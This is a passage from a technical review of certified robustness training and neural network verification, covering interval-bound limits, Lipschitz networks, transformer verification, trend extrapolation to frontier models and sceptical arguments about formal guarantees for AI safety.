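Networks with a single hidden layer face a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues considered points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. They proved that, for a fixed radius α of at most 1, interval bounds cannot certify any single-hidden-layer network on all the points once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them. That is nine points at α = 0.5 and 25 at α = 0.1. Such a network can still be robust on any number of these points. Interval bounds fail to prove this because the function has to change direction at every point, which takes neurons with opposing slopes. These slopes partly cancel in the function but add up in the interval bounds. The limit does not apply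 to CNN7, which has several hidden layers.

Baader and colleagues asked whether tighter relaxations avoid such limits. They call bounds precise if the bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box. For functions of one input, the tighter relaxations do better than intervals. For example, the absolute value of x can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x is between −1 and 1, each term ranges from 0 to 1, so intervals give an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 1. Wong and Kolter's triangles bound the two terms from above by the lines (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1.

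With two inputs, even the triangles fail on a very simple function, the larger of x and y:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1. The triangle's upper line then bounds max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) by y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network representing max(x, y) has precise triangle bounds. Their proof examines a tiny region around a point where x equals y. Any ReLU that switches on or off in that region does so along the line x = y, and they show that the whole network can be replaced by a single ReLU without loosening the bounds. That leaves y + ReLU(x − y), whose triangle bound is imprecise.

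This result covers every relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, including intervals and CROWN, but not branch and bound or relaxations that treat several neurons jointly. It also applies only to exact bounds. The 2020 theorem extends to the tighter relaxations, so they too can come as close to the true range as desired.

Experiments also suggest that loose bounds do not fully explain the gap. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues' CTBench certified 98.52% of the test images, while its best adversarially trained network withstood attack on 98.97%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verifiers can certify nearly all the images on which certified networks seem robust, so if interval bounds lower the results at this radius, they must do so during training.

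### How do interval bounds restrict the weights?

Gradient descent can make interval bounds tighter by changing the weights, but this leaves fewer functions for the network to represent. An earlier study by Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measures the effect with a ratio called propagation tightness:

propagation tightness = radius of the true output range / radius of the IBP interval

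A value of 1 means that the interval is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is far too wide. For a network with two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, and a radius of ε for every input, the two radii are:

true radius = |W₂ × W₁| × ε

IBP radius = |W₂| × |W₁| × ε

The true radius comes from multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values, which lets opposing contributions cancel. IBP takes each layer's absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation.

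To get an estimate for a ReLU network, Mao, Müller and colleagues kept each ReLU in the phase it has for the unaltered image and treated the network as linear around that image. They compared the estimate with exact values for a small MNIST network. The error was at most about 0.5% at radii up to 0.05, and 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, both ReLUs are active at the input (0.5, 0.4), so the margin h₁ − 2h₂ equals 3x₂ − x₁ nearby. For small ε, changing each input by up to ε can move the margin by at most 4ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε, and so gives the margin a radius of 2ε + 2 × 2ε = 6ε. The tightness is the ratio of these, 4ε/6ε, or about 0.67. The replacement network computes the same margin with one input per hidden neuron, so its IBP radius is 4ε and its tightness is 1.

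In a network with two linear layers, the interval is perfectly tight only if, for every pair of input and output, all the paths through the hidden neurons push the output in the same direction. If the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the two layers combine into a matrix with d² entries, and perfect tightness leaves only 2d − 1 of their signs free. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 signs determine the other 81.

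### Why does depth hurt, and why does width help?

Before training, the contributions that reach an output through n hidden neurons have random signs, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of n. IBP instead adds their absolute values, and that sum grows in proportion to n. Mao, Müller and colleagues showed that the expected tightness of two linear layers is therefore about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons.

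Each further pair of layers multiplies the looseness. For six linear layers with 500 neurons between each, their formula gives a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002, so the interval is more than 5,000 times too wide. They measured the same pattern in ReLU networks, where tightness fell gradually with width but exponentially with depth.

The starting weights of Shi and colleagues stop the intervals from growing from layer to layer, but rescaling the weights shrinks the true range and the computed interval by the same factor. Only training can change the ratio between the two, and a deeper network starts further from a tight solution.

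Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, using IBP at 2/255. The share of training images they could certify with intervals peaked at seven layers and then fell. When they widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual number of neurons, this share kept rising, but by less and less. Because these were training images, the decline with depth shows that deeper networks had trouble fitting the data, not just generalizing from it.

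A simplified model explains why wide layers help even though they start out with looser bounds. Suppose one linear layer compresses an image with d pixel values to k numbers, and another restores it. If the images vary in only k independent ways, the restoration can be perfect. But the intervals around the pixel values widen, because each of the k numbers mixes many pixels. If the compression is chosen at random and d is very large, IBP widens the intervals by a factor of about 0.64k on average, while the true range grows by a factor of about 0.8 times the square root of k. With k at 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. If k equals d, the layer can copy each pixel value separately, and the intervals need not widen.

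Widening the network raises certified accuracy only modestly, however. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues doubled the width of CNN7 for several methods. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 55.85% to 56.18% for IBP, from 62.84% to 63.28% for SABR and from 60.87% to 62.03% for IBP-R. At 8/255, SABR rose from 34.12% to 34.95%, but IBP fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, which contradicts their conclusion that width improved certified accuracy in every setting. Limited width can therefore account for only a small part of the shortfall.

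### Does a weaker restriction raise certified accuracy?

Mao and colleagues also compared training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. The clean and certified accuracies of COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. A dash means there is no certified result.

| Training method | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
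| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. This is good evidence that the restriction on the weights lowers clean accuracy, although the methods differ in other ways.

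The effect of tightness on certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, a tightness of 0.033 was enough for the best result, and IBP's much tighter network certified 10.7 points less. At 8/255, the two methods with a tightness of at least 0.95 certified at least 3 points more than the others. In another experiment, with a three-layer network, high tightness lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raised it at radii of 0.01 and above. That network's turning point is therefore close to 2/255 (about 0.008) and well below 8/255 (about 0.031).

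CTBench found a similar pattern on CNN7. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to 0. At the large radii, the relationship was unclear, and networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Weakening the restriction therefore reliably improves a network at small radii but not at large ones. The hybrid methods' gains in certified accuracy likewise came almost entirely at 2/255.

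Inactive neurons are another possible sign of too much restriction, because IBP switches many neurons off to keep its intervals narrow. CTBench measured the share of neurons active on an unaltered image. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had fewer active neurons than the IBP network but higher clean and certified accuracy, so a large number of inactive neurons is not harmful in itself.

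At a radius of 0.3, where IBP loses more clean accuracy, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP did. Mao and colleagues suggest that the key is being able to keep neurons active when the task requires it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training did this, but none of the certified training methods did. This fits the plateau at that radius but does not establish that the inactive neurons cause it.

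There is also reason to doubt that the restriction reduces robustness much at large radii. In CTBench at 8/255, a CNN7 trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training, which has no interval bounds to satisfy, withstood attack on 35.93% of the images, compared with 36.02% for MTL-IBP and 36.11% for SABR. The MTL-IBP and SABR networks had lower clean accuracy than the PGD network but were no less robust.

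*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger version of this result. On CIFAR-10 at large radii, they found that pure IBP could produce more empirically robust networks than adversarial training with a ten-step attack, but only with shallower networks and longer training.

EDAC, a better form of adversarial training, changes the comparison by bringing the CNN7 to 42.48% accuracy under attack, about 6 points more than any certified training method in CTBench. The restriction may therefore account for a few points of lost robustness at 8/255, but most of the certified shortfall remains without it.

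A more robust teacher does not necessarily help either. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher in CC-Dist with a type of ResNet-18. The new teacher withstood a PGD attack on 39.98% of the images, compared with 36.07% for the old one, but the student's certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. The test is preliminary because the ResNet-18 trained for 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100.

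### Are ReLU networks the wrong kind of network?

SortNet, the 2022 network that still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, is certified differently. It is 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm, so changing each input value by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. The correct class's score can fall by ε while a rival's rises by ε, so the margin between them can shrink by at most 2ε. The network is therefore certifiably robust on an image if the correct class's margin over every rival is greater than 2ε (about 0.063 at 8/255) on the unaltered image.

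This check needs only one ordinary pass through the network and no branch and bound. For a network whose scores can change by up to L times the change in the input, *Lipschitz Thinking* gives a general formula, which for the L-infinity norm is:

certified radius = smallest margin / 2L

The formula holds for any network with a known L, but for most networks the known L is so large that the certified radius is tiny. Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this by using only operations that cannot enlarge a change in their input. In the L-infinity norm, these include sorting a list of numbers and taking a weighted sum, provided that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

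The table compares SortNet's results, as De Palma lists them, with the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the earlier sections.

| Benchmark | SortNet, clean (%) | SortNet, certified (%) | Best ReLU network, certified (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 | 35.84 | +4.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 65.08 | −8.14 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 | 18.18 | 30.67 | −12.49 |
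| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79 | 9.54 | 14.12 | −4.58 |

SortNet's lead at 8/255 is larger than the whole rise in certified accuracy among ReLU networks since 2018. SortNet's clean accuracy is also close to that of the best certified ReLU networks, so the lead does not come from sacrificing it. The plateau at this radius is therefore not a limit on all deterministic certificates.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. The 2020 approximation theorem is evidence against a strict version of this idea. SortNet's margins are continuous, so some ReLU network has interval bounds that certify every image SortNet certifies. Any disadvantage of ReLU networks must therefore come from the size they would need or the difficulty of training them. The adversarially trained CNN7 is also evidence against the strict version, since it withstands attack on 42.48% of the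 images, slightly more than SortNet certifies.

SortNet's results at smaller radii may be weak because its 1-Lipschitz restriction applies everywhere and at every radius. At 2/255, the best ReLU networks have more freedom than a 1-Lipschitz network because they can leave their interval bounds very loose and rely on branch and bound. At 8/255, they lose most of that freedom because their interval bounds have to be nearly tight. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly. The comparison may also be unfair to SortNet, since its figures date from 2022 and ReLU networks have had several more years of tuning.

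Other Lipschitz networks have become far larger. LipNeXt, from January 2026, has billions of parameters. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, each of its layers multiplies the values at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts values between positions, and then multiplies by the matrix's transpose. None of these steps changes the Euclidean length of a vector, and the optimizer keeps the matrix orthogonal throughout training. Certifying such a network takes only one pass, so verification does not limit its size as it limits the size of ReLU networks.

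LipNeXt's results do not belong on the same curve as those in this record, because its certificates limit the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of a change rather than its largest entry. If all n values of an image change by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε × √n, and √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10. A Euclidean certificate would therefore need a radius of 0.43 to cover every change of up to 2/255 per value, and 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8/255. For a full-size ImageNet image, it would need a radius of 1.52 to cover changes of up to 1/255.

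Converting in the other direction weakens the guarantee just as much. An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 guarantees protection only against Euclidean changes of up to 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole change into a single pixel value. A percentage certified under one norm therefore does not give a useful percentage under the other.

### Do the data set the limit?

The data could hold certified accuracy down if there are too few training images, or if images of different classes are too similar for any classifier to separate them robustly.

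Some evidence suggests that more training images would help. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues found that published settings for certified training often led to strong overfitting, so they increased the penalty on large weights. The leading adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 also used generated images, far more than the 50,000 real ones that certified networks are usually trained on. De Palma notes that generated images improve SortNet's results at 8/255, citing a 2024 paper by Altstidl and colleagues.

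ReLU networks probably wouldn't benefit as much from more data at that radius. For CC-Dist, De Palma used a weight penalty of 5 × 10⁻⁵ on TinyImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. He used none at 8/255, following settings that had worked well in earlier experiments. This suggests that overfitting is a smaller problem at the larger radius, perhaps because the interval bounds already restrict the weights. If so, more data would help these networks most at small radii, where certified accuracy is still rising.

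The other possibility is a ceiling that no amount of training data can raise. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given kind of data. It is above zero if the same image can belong to different classes. Requiring robustness raises it further, because when two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, the ε-balls around them share at least one point, and no classifier can give that point both labels.

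A one-dimensional example shows how such a ceiling arises. Suppose every image is a single brightness value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class is "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" above it. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 makes no errors on unaltered images. But a perturbation of up to ε can push any image within ε of the threshold across it, and a fraction 2ε of images are that close. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore 1 − 2ε, or 98.4% at 2/255 and 93.7% at 8/255. If there were instead a gap of more than 2ε between the classes, a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy.

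A ceiling for CIFAR-10 depends in the same way on how many images lie near the boundaries between classes. Nobody knows the true distribution of these images, so calculating the ceiling means estimating that distribution in 3,072 dimensions from a limited sample. The calculated ceiling depends heavily on how the estimate treats the space between the sampled images.

Accuracy under attack is a rougher check that avoids this problem, because any ceiling set by the data applies to every classifier, certified or not. At 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench withstands attack on 73.71% of the images, while SortNet certifies 40.39%. Even if the attacks had missed a weakness in a third of the images that seemed robust, about 49% would remain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, which also suggests a high ceiling. Current certified results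 at this radius are therefore probably far below what the data allow.

The case is weaker at 2/255, where the same network's accuracy under attack should be at least 8.63 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. That difference would disappear only if attacks had missed a weakness in about 12% of the images that appear robust, which is unlikely but more plausible than the error needed at 8/255.

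On MNIST, by contrast, difficult images may account for most of the remaining failures. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six certified training methods succeeded on each of the 10,000 test images. All six failed on 93 images at a radius of 0.1 and on 452 at a radius of 0.3. If the methods failed independently, all six would fail on almost no images. These shared failures make up most of the 148 and 605 images, respectively, that the best single network failed to certify.

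Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically hard, and they found similar overlaps on other datasets and architectures. But all six methods train with interval bounds, which could give them a common weakness. The adversarially trained EDAC networks, which use no such bounds, failed under attack on 105 and 498 images at the two radii. These totals are close to 93 and 452, as expected if the images themselves were the problem, but the benchmark does not show whether the same images are involved.

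## How far can the trend be extrapolated to frontier models?

If certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising in a straight line, it would reach CNN7's standard accuracy in about 13 years, 43 years or more than 300, depending on the radius and the starting date. These figures are arithmetic, not forecasts, and apply only to CNN7. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are far larger and contain operations that current bounds handle poorly. They also need to meet requirements that nobody has managed to state formally.

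### What do straight lines predict?

The table extrapolates certified accuracy at its average rate of increase since the starting network. The last network used to calculate that rate is AD-CERT, from June 2026, on CIFAR-10 and the re-tuned MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues, from August, on TinyImageNet. The target is CNN7's clean accuracy with standard training, which is 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

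| Benchmark | Starting network | Rise (points) | Points per year | Years to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP, October 2018 | 15.06 | 1.96 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, October 2022 | 2.24 | 0.61 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP, October 2018 | 3.80 | 0.50 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP with better training, March 2021 | 0.87 | 0.17 | over 300 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP with better training, March 2021 | 12.80 | 2.39 | 7 |

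A single new network can move these dates by more than a decade. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, whose benchmarks include a CNN7 with 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255. These figures are 4.33 and 0.96 points higher than AD-CERT's, so AD-CERT no longer holds the record at this radius. With the new network as the end point, the estimate falls from 43 years to 29.

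The new record also used an existing training loss, MTL-IBP, which had a certified accuracy of 63.24% when it came out in 2023. Better tuning can also flatten the trend line if it raises the starting point. Based on the trend from CROWN-IBP's published result in 2019, certified accuracy would reach the target in about 17 years. If CROWN-IBP had started at the 60.94% that Kaulen and colleagues later achieved with it, reaching the target would take about 44 years.

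Fitting the trend to the best published results also distorts it, because those results reflect longer searches and changes in the balance between clean and certified accuracy as well as better training.

Linear extrapolation also doesn't account for upper limits on accuracy. At the 2018 to 2026 rate, certified accuracy at 2/255 would pass 73.62%, the best accuracy under attack of any CNN7 in this record, before the end of 2030. Further progress would then require networks that are more robust, not just easier to verify. At 8/255, the target of 91.27% is slightly above the roughly 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect human accuracy to level off.

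Other curves fit the same end points equally well. The certified shortfall at 2/255 fell from 41.25 points with IBP to 26.19 with AD-CERT, or by almost 6% a year if it shrinks by a constant percentage instead of a constant number of points. At that rate, the shortfall would still be 12 points after another 13 years, when the straight line reaches zero. It would take about 55 years to fall to one point.

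The seven-year estimate for TinyImageNet is due as much to a low target as to fast progress. At the same rate, certified accuracy would take 25 years to reach the 90% that large pretrained networks exceed on this dataset. More than a third of the rise behind that rate came from re-tuning MTL-IBP after 2023.

### How much larger are frontier models?

The CIFAR-10 version of CNN7 has about 17 million parameters (adjustable weights). Developers often keep the sizes of frontier models secret, but Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 60,000 times as many. The table compares Kimi K2 with networks that researchers have at least partly verified.

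| Network | Parameters | What researchers certified |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000 to 76,000 | Selected CIFAR-10 images at 1/255 |
| CNN7 for CIFAR-10 | About 17 million | Whole test sets |
| Image generators in VNN-COMP | Up to 68 million | Properties with five varying inputs |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Single attention heads |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 selected properties |
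| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | – |

Parameter counts alone make verification look more advanced than it is. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The contest's winning verifier, αβ-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier that takes full-size images. These properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Certificates therefore exist at full ImageNet resolution, but proving 18 chosen properties does not establish a certified accuracy.

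Even a modest increase in size already causes trouble. The benchmark with the record CNN7 also includes a wider version, and αβ-CROWN checked 10,000 test images for each with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network at 2/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| Wider CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |

The wider network is more accurate on unaltered images but has almost 6 points less certified accuracy. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would lead 74.61% to 72.62%, so the extra width may have improved the network while making it too hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major bottleneck for further progress. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images timed out for either width, so a faster verifier would help much less there.

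LipNeXt shows that large models can be certified if their architecture makes the proof easy. But Lipschitz certificates require a known limit on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and *Lipschitz Thinking* identifies attention as the one standard layer without such a limit. Attention is the central operation in most frontier language models.

### What does attention do to the bounds?

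These language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its attention heads then pass information between tokens. Each head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

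CNN7 multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but an attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose an entry q of the query and an entry k of the key each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and also at most k. If q is 0.2 and k is 0.9, the product is 0.18, so q is a tight bound and k a loose one. If the values are swapped, k becomes the tight bound, but a linear method has to use one formula for the whole range.

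The leading method until recently always chose the same one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two with a ReLU. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k). A ReLU is never less than α times its input if α lies between 0 and 1, which gives a bound that is linear again:

q × k ≤ (1 − α) × q + α × k

Gradient descent then optimizes α for every product in the network. On six-layer transformers, this certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did. The difference was small with one layer, because looseness builds up less.

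Liu and colleagues tested small models: transformers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. The models classify reviews as positive or negative, and the perturbation changes the numbers that represent a single word. Liu and colleagues report the largest radius that the verifier can certify around a sentence, which is not comparable with certified accuracy on images. They say transformer verification is at a very early stage.

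Most of their models also leave out part of the usual architecture. A transformer normally applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The standard transformers in this study omit the division. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP instead use batch normalization, which is a fixed linear operation after training.

Those vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%. The benchmark uses 200 images for which attacks had found no counterexample and simple linear bounds had given no proof. At 1/255, half the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, αβ-CROWN certified 123 of them within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The contest accepts a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark excludes images with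 known counterexamples, so it is a poor test of ACT's claim.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The paper proves that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard when the query can vary and each token lies in a box, even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, the problem can be solved efficiently. The main difficulty is therefore the product of query and key, not softmax.

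The next table shows how much each bound overestimated the worst case, as a multiple of the range over which the head's output can actually move. Every token could change by up to 0.1% or 1% of its length. The figures are medians over 720 combinations of head and text.

| Bound | Change of 0.1% | Change of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| CROWN | 0.083 | 2.17 |
| Ataei's certificate | 0.009 | 0.098 |

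Interval bounds, which the best certified training methods rely on, are useless for GPT-2's attention heads even when the changes are tiny. Ataei's certificate is far tighter, but it took a median of 22 seconds for one head, one text position and one output direction, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN. Covering all 144 heads for one position and direction would take almost an hour, and would still certify each head separately rather than GPT-2 as a whole.

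Layer normalization also loosens the bounds. In GPT-2 small, it computes the variance of the 768 numbers that represent each token. A change of limited total length cannot move all 768 numbers as far as possible at once, but a method that bounds each number separately assumes that it can. Ataei showed that this assumption overestimates, by a factor of 767, the part of the variance that grows with the square of the change. For whole GPT-2 blocks, which combine attention with other layers, Ataei predicted a median overestimate of about 140-fold for the corresponding part of the output. The measured looseness of CROWN's bounds closely followed the predictions.

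*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) follows certificates through successive blocks of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It represents each token's possible values with a polynomial version of the zonotope, which can describe the query-key product exactly if no layer normalization comes before that product. Softmax, layer normalization and the models' smooth activation functions still require approximations. The paper certifies findings about a model's inner workings, such as which token a head attends to most, not whether the model's answer is safe.

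These results don't rule out certifiable transformers. GPT-2 was not trained to keep bounds tight, and an adversarially trained CNN7 is also almost impossible to certify. Certified training made CNN7 certifiable and might do the same for transformers. One of the two vision transformers in VNN-COMP was trained with a small interval loss. But none of these studies used certified training on a language model even as large as GPT-2 small, so they provide no trend to extrapolate to frontier models.

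### What would a certificate for a language model have to say?

On CIFAR-10, the requirement is simply that the model's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than ε. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which can be identified because the test images have labels. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that in use there are no labels, so a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If the prediction is wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every nearby image.

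For a language model, even the set of allowed inputs is hard to define. For an image, the set is a box of pixel values that a few numbers describe, and all the images in it look alike to a person. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions from a language model can rewrite the whole prompt, and no known box contains all the ways of asking for the same thing. The number of inputs is not the main problem, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the 10^2147 8-bit images within 2/255 of a CIFAR-10 image.

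The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP covers medical questions and questions about whether a chatbot is a robot, which the chatbot should answer honestly. The designers produced many variants of each sentence, some with a language model. They converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing all of these lists. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters had to recognize every point in the box as the same kind of question.

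The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662 (61%). It is unclear what either result means for real sentences, because a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover rephrasings that fall outside the box. The verified classifier would also serve only as a filter, and the language model behind it would remain unverified.

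The required output is even harder to define. On CIFAR-10, the requirement is that the correct class, such as cat, gets the highest of ten scores. Whether a text is harmful depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do with it, and there is no agreed mathematical definition. Certified training needs that definition before it can begin, so more results on CIFAR-10 cannot provide it.

### Could verifying smaller components be enough?

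Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for formal guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A frontier model could, for example, design a small controller or write a program, and the verifier would check only that product before anyone used it, so the proof need not cover every weight of the frontier model.

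Verification has advanced most on small controllers. VNN-COMP still uses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, which have only five inputs each. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property.

Another VNN-COMP benchmark has the same three parts. A neural network controls a simulated drone, a second network serves as the world model by imitating the drone's physics, and the specification requires the drone to return to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. The two best tools settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The combined network has only 275 parameters and six inputs.

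These results support the idea of verifying components that have few inputs and a precise job. They support it much less for components that interpret images or text. CIFAR-10 classifiers are also small and have a simple specification, but even the best certified ReLU network at 8/255 has no guarantee of a correct answer for almost two-thirds of the images. If a controller relies on such a classifier to recognize an obstacle, a proof about the controller alone does not cover the classifier's mistakes.

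Current verifiers also fall short of the proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want. VNN-COMP requires a tool to supply a counterexample when it reports a violation, but does not require any checkable evidence when it reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest.

### Could AI speed up the research?

Progress could become much faster than any past rate if AI does more of the research, and direct evidence of this appeared for verification in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second of 13 tools in VNN-COMP, with 2,279 points in the main track, compared with 2,344 for αβ-CROWN and 1,814 for PyRAT. Vibecheck had no penalties for incorrect answers, while αβ-CROWN had one.

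For *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used generative AI throughout, including for the key ideas, proofs and software. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, and Murray himself reviewed the definitions and theorem statements. This division of labour suits verification well because a computer can reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but people still have to decide whether the theorem proved is the one they need.

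So far, though, AI has caught up with the best verifiers but not overtaken them. On a benchmark of 60 difficult cases from certified training, αβ-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. Even a perfect verifier would add at most 6.58 points to the certified accuracy of the record network at 2/255, and 1.34 points to that of the benchmark's CNN7 at 8/255.

Larger gains would have to come from training. Automated searches have raised certified accuracy on TinyImageNet and at radius 2/255, and AI agents could run many more of them. At 8/255, the same kind of search found almost no improvement, which suggests that more trials with the same methods would not be enough. SortNet's higher certified accuracy shows that better designs exist at that radius, and AI might find others. The record contains no example of AI doing so yet, but it covers too little of the period of AI-driven research to count as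 evidence against the possibility.

### How well do the sceptical arguments fit the record?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of research made slow progress even on toy problems such as robustness to small changes to images. They argue that the problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate with language models, and warn that another decade may bring little meaningful progress.

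This account closely fits the results at 8/255, where certified accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point in five years. It is too pessimistic about small radii, because certified accuracy there has kept rising on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

Certificates also avoid one of the evaluation problems, because a stronger attack cannot overturn a valid proof. But they did not prevent researchers from comparing unequally tuned methods or choosing settings on the test images. They do not resolve the lack of a clear definition either, which is the objection most relevant to language models.

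Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises the more basic objection that a formal proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model that connects the two. In the drone benchmark, the proofs hold for the network that imitates the drone's physics, and a real drone may behave differently.

Most certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray tested a formally verified certifier on three image classifiers and found false certificates, in which a certified image had a neighbour that the running network classified differently. With ordinary weights, these occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less, and he found none for test images at the usual radii.

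Murray then added large numbers to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this leaves the network almost unchanged, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two points of accuracy. The certifier did not detect the change, although 7.9% of its certificates for test images were now false. Murray's own certifier rejects every certificate for which he found a counterexample. It can do so because the rules of rounding are known exactly, whereas the ways people might use a language model's answer are not.
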